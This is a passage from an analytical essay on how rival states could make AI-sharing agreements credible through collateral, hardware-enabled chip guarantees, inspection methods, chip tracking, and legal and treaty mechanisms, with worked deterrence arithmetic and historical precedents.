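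A leader with overwhelming force might also take the chips back. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw the leader attack. The leader would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. The host's ability to destroy the chips helps less with a promise to share tools, because the leader would probably break that promise slowly, by letting updates lapse, and would have months to put pressure on the host.

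A host country holding tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips would profit by ruling that the leader had cheated. Requiring the host to destroy the chips rather than keep them would remove that motive. Housing the chips in the laggard's country would make the threat of seizure more believable, but the laggard could then seize them even if the leader had not broken the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a party leaving an agreement might take whatever resources are on its territory.

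The nearest thing to such a deposit today is a one-gigawatt computing cluster planned for Abu Dhabi. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* describes the deal that includes it. The United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates' government and approved Emirati companies buy AI chips without a separate licence each time, and tied this to Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. The United States is evidently willing to see a very large cluster built abroad, but this one would be poor collateral for a promise to China. The Emirates rely on the United States for chips and military protection and would be very unlikely to seize American property on China's behalf.

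Harack and colleagues also sketch an arrangement that would work like collateral but need no host. States would train AI only in large data centres at known sites, where a rival could attack them, and would run finished systems in mobile data centres at secret locations. A leader that prepared to leave the agreement would put its future AI at risk, but a rival could not disarm the leader by striking first. Harack and colleagues call such mobile data centres highly speculative. The scheme also relies on the threat of attack to keep the peace.

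### Chips that cannot break the promise

A leader that has posted collateral can still break its promise and forfeit the collateral, but hardware might make breaking the promise impossible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed "guarantee processor", which would sit in the same device as an AI chip and let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. It could show, for example, that the chip had never run a certain model and would not run it next year.

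*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, explains how rivals could use such devices to bind themselves. Each state would commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed term if the other did the same, and not even the owner could cancel the commitment early. The states would renew well before the term ended. If terms lasted two years and renewal was due six months before the end, a laggard would have at least six months' warning that the leader meant to stop. A new president would inherit the locked chips, so the commitment would physically bind a later government until the term ended.

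A suitable rule for bargaining tools would be hard to write. The processor could not easily distinguish a model planning talks over the strait from one drafting a company's sales contract. It could more easily check the model's digital fingerprint against a list of versions that the laggard had received. But if that rule covered every chip in the country, it would shut down all the leader's private models. If it covered only certain government data centres, officials could run a better model somewhere else.

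Whoever controls a lock on chips could also use it as a weapon. In one design, chips slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence, so a rival that issued the licences could cripple the leader's economy in a crisis by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the leader issues licences to its own chips from a few machines that the rival can watch. The rival would learn about any undeclared cluster but could not switch it off.

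Nobody has built a guarantee processor that two rivals would trust, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing the technology would take several years. Even highly certified security hardware can fail. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one such Intel module with a laptop in 2020. If existing AI chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

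Patell and Guest consider another device that would automatically lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if the leader broke its promise. Their example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects that the leader has struck first. For the missile treaty, the leader's own launcher detector might lock if the laggard's update did not arrive.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has been cited as a precedent for automatic penalties. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions on Iran would then return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. This automatic penalty applied only to Iran, the weaker side. The United States faced no such penalty when it left the deal in 2018, while UN inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism against Iran in August 2025.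 The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

An automatic penalty can also go off by mistake. The two states could let a council cancel the penalty, but a powerful leader might then pressure its members. The leader could also train a new system without the lock. Patell and Guest reply that replacements cost money, and that the penalty could apply to any attempt to build one, if someone detected it.

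### What inspectors could detect

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of large-scale AI work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that:

- the state really produced its declared models and results in the way it claims;
- those models follow the agreed rules;
- known data centres are not doing undeclared work;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A careful cheat will exploit the task that inspectors do worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. Suppose inspectors had a 95%, 90% and 80% chance of catching a breach at three of the tasks, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The leader would then hide a data centre, and deterring it from cheating for a gain of 100 would require collateral of more than 333. Better inspection of declared data centres would not reduce that figure.

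Using several independent methods for the same task raises the chance of detection. Three methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre would together have about a 66% chance, which would reduce the collateral needed to about 152. Baker and colleagues describe six such methods, three technical and three that depend on people, and think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. Real methods are unlikely to be fully independent, since a state that is good at keeping secrets may defeat several at once.

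The main methods are at very different stages of development:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computing features in AI chips | Products on sale and a small trial | Protection against attacks by states |
| Power meters and other sensors | Suitable sensors, perhaps | A reliable way to tell from the readings what the chips computed |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Small pilots | A defence against records faked to pass the test |
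| Devices that record traffic between chips | Designs | Redesigned network hardware, for the strongest versions |
| A neutral data centre that both sides trust | Designs | Hardware and a site that both sides have inspected |
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews, inspections and cameras | Long experience in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a small, loyal team |

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the timetable. They think engineers might be able to design and install checking devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. They judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. In their view, deals to transfer knowledge or resources can already be verified, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not yet been peer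 reviewed, stress that nobody has built many of the technologies or tested them under attack. In *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026), the promise of credible checks that don't expose secrets still depends on new tools.

To trust a promise to share tools, the laggard needs to verify both that the software it received works and that the leader isn't running something better. It can check the first today, but the second requires verifying what happens inside the leader's data centres. A launcher detector mounted on a military drone would be even harder to check than software in a data centre, because Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

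These methods are also designed to detect very large projects. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they expect checks from outside the chips to miss a small fraction of the work. Missing that much may be acceptable for a rule against training a dangerous new model, but a better negotiator might need only a little extra training. In Kong and colleagues' tariff game, memory improved the negotiator without any retraining. Even an excellent inspection system might therefore fail to show that two states had equal bargaining tools.

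The two sides could still check afterwards which negotiating model the leader had used. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, short codes that make any later change to a file detectable without revealing its contents. The leader could give the laggard such a code for its model before the talks on the strait began. A year after signing, it would make the model available in a neutral data centre, where both sides could confirm that it matched the code and run agreed tests on it. The delay would protect the leader's secrets during the talks, but a third party would have to hold the collateral until the tests were over. The leader would also have to show that its delegation had not used a second model.

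### Finding hidden data centres

In the early 1980s, international inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Iraq did secret weapons work in other buildings at the same site. An AI agreement that allowed visits only to declared data centres would have the same weakness.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, examines a system for tracking the chips themselves. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and states would report where their chips and chipmaking machines were. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 5% of a country's chips were missing from their declared locations, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one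 missing chip. The method works best for chips made after tracking begins, because millions of others are already in use.

Satellite pictures and suppliers' records could point inspectors to suspicious buildings. A state might put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build one, and their staff could reveal the project.

The more people know about a secret AI project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If 100 people knew about a hidden project and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If AI did most of the research and only ten people knew, the chance would be about 18%. Violations also become easier as chips and training methods improve, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep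 a given level of AI out of reach forever.

### What the law can stop

A treaty would oblige later governments of the leading country to keep sharing, but they could withdraw from it. American presidents gave the required six months' notice and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. A treaty on AI tools could require longer notice, or a final update of the tools on the day of withdrawal. It could therefore ensure that a law-abiding government gave warning before it left.

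An act of Congress is harder for a president to undo alone. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. A similar law could protect an agreement to share tools, but a later Congress could repeal it, or a president might ignore it. In 2019 Congress required the government to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and its Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional.

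Patell and Guest looked at laws that could restrain an American first strike. Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have often argued that limited operations are not wars, as they did over Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. One reform bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted or was likely to last more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-directed strike, which might take minutes and involve no soldiers. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of a secret operation to eight congressional leaders. Stricter rules would make a strike more politically damaging at home, but a laggard could not rely on them to prevent one.

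Sharing would probably also need exemptions from the leader's export controls. A system that finds hidden launchers would probably count as military technology, which American law has barred from export to China since 1990 unless the president reports that an exception is in the national interest. An exemption would allow the current government to deliver the tools but would not oblige the next one to keep delivering them.

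US rules on AI exports have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on advanced chips and the storage of model weights. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as dividing countries into close allies, arms-embargoed states such as China, and a large group in between. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In December it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which export controls had previously blocked, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). By late 2026 it was tightening other limits again. Because an exemption could also be reversed, a laggard should value it only for what it delivers before it ends.

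The leader worries, in turn, that the laggard will break the conditions attached to an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences for sales to China that require sellers to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. According to the paper, these conditions are very hard to check because buyers can move chips after import and hide behind shell companies. Software is easier to move than chips, so a condition that the laggard's army must not use a shared model would be even harder to check. Joint export controls against other countries would not solve the problem of trust either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that such controls are difficult to make robust against a member that later breaks the deal.

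Outside guarantors have a mixed record. Britain guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 and went to war when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. In 1925 Britain and Italy guaranteed that the Rhineland would stay demilitarised, but neither acted when German troops marched in in 1936. A guarantor needs both the strength to punish a breach and a reason to do so when the breach happens.

No single country could punish the United States militarily without suffering unacceptable harm itself. The countries that supply its chips have more realistic leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to stop supplies if the United States broke its promise. But both governments depend on American protection, and the threat would weaken as the United States built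 more of its own chip factories.

### Checking the first steps

The plan is circular because the laggard needs good verification tools to be sure the leader is keeping the agreement, but it gets those tools only through the agreement. If it uses the leader's software to inspect the leader, it has to trust the party it is checking.

The two sides could verify some of the first steps with older methods. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and could X-ray railway cars large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Similar visits would be enough to show that the laggard had opened a missile factory to inspectors. The laggard's engineers could test the first program they received on factories whose electricity use and output they already knew.

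*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the nuclear agency's inspection methods with the needs of AI agreements. Some have obvious uses in AI, such as counting chips, putting seals and cameras on a server room, and comparing a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and interviews could also start at short notice, because they need no new technology. But an inspector in a server room cannot see how capable the model on the machines is.

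Weak checks are enough if the leader has little to gain by cheating. If withholding part of the first electricity program would gain it only 10, and inspectors had a 30% chance of noticing, collateral of just over 33 would deter it. Withholding the best launcher detector would gain it 300, so deterring that would take collateral of more than 1,000 at the same 30% chance, or about 333 if better tools raised the chance to 90%. The states could therefore begin with small transfers under older inspection methods, and use what they learned to build the tools needed to check larger ones.

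This plan depends on verification improving as fast as the gain from cheating grows. If the verification equipment takes five years and the leader's advantage becomes decisive in three, then for two years neither inspectors nor any realistic collateral can hold the leader to its promise. Starting work on the equipment before an agreement would shorten that period. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would put up serious collateral today, but testing sensors and building a neutral data centre would not require it to give up any advantage yet.
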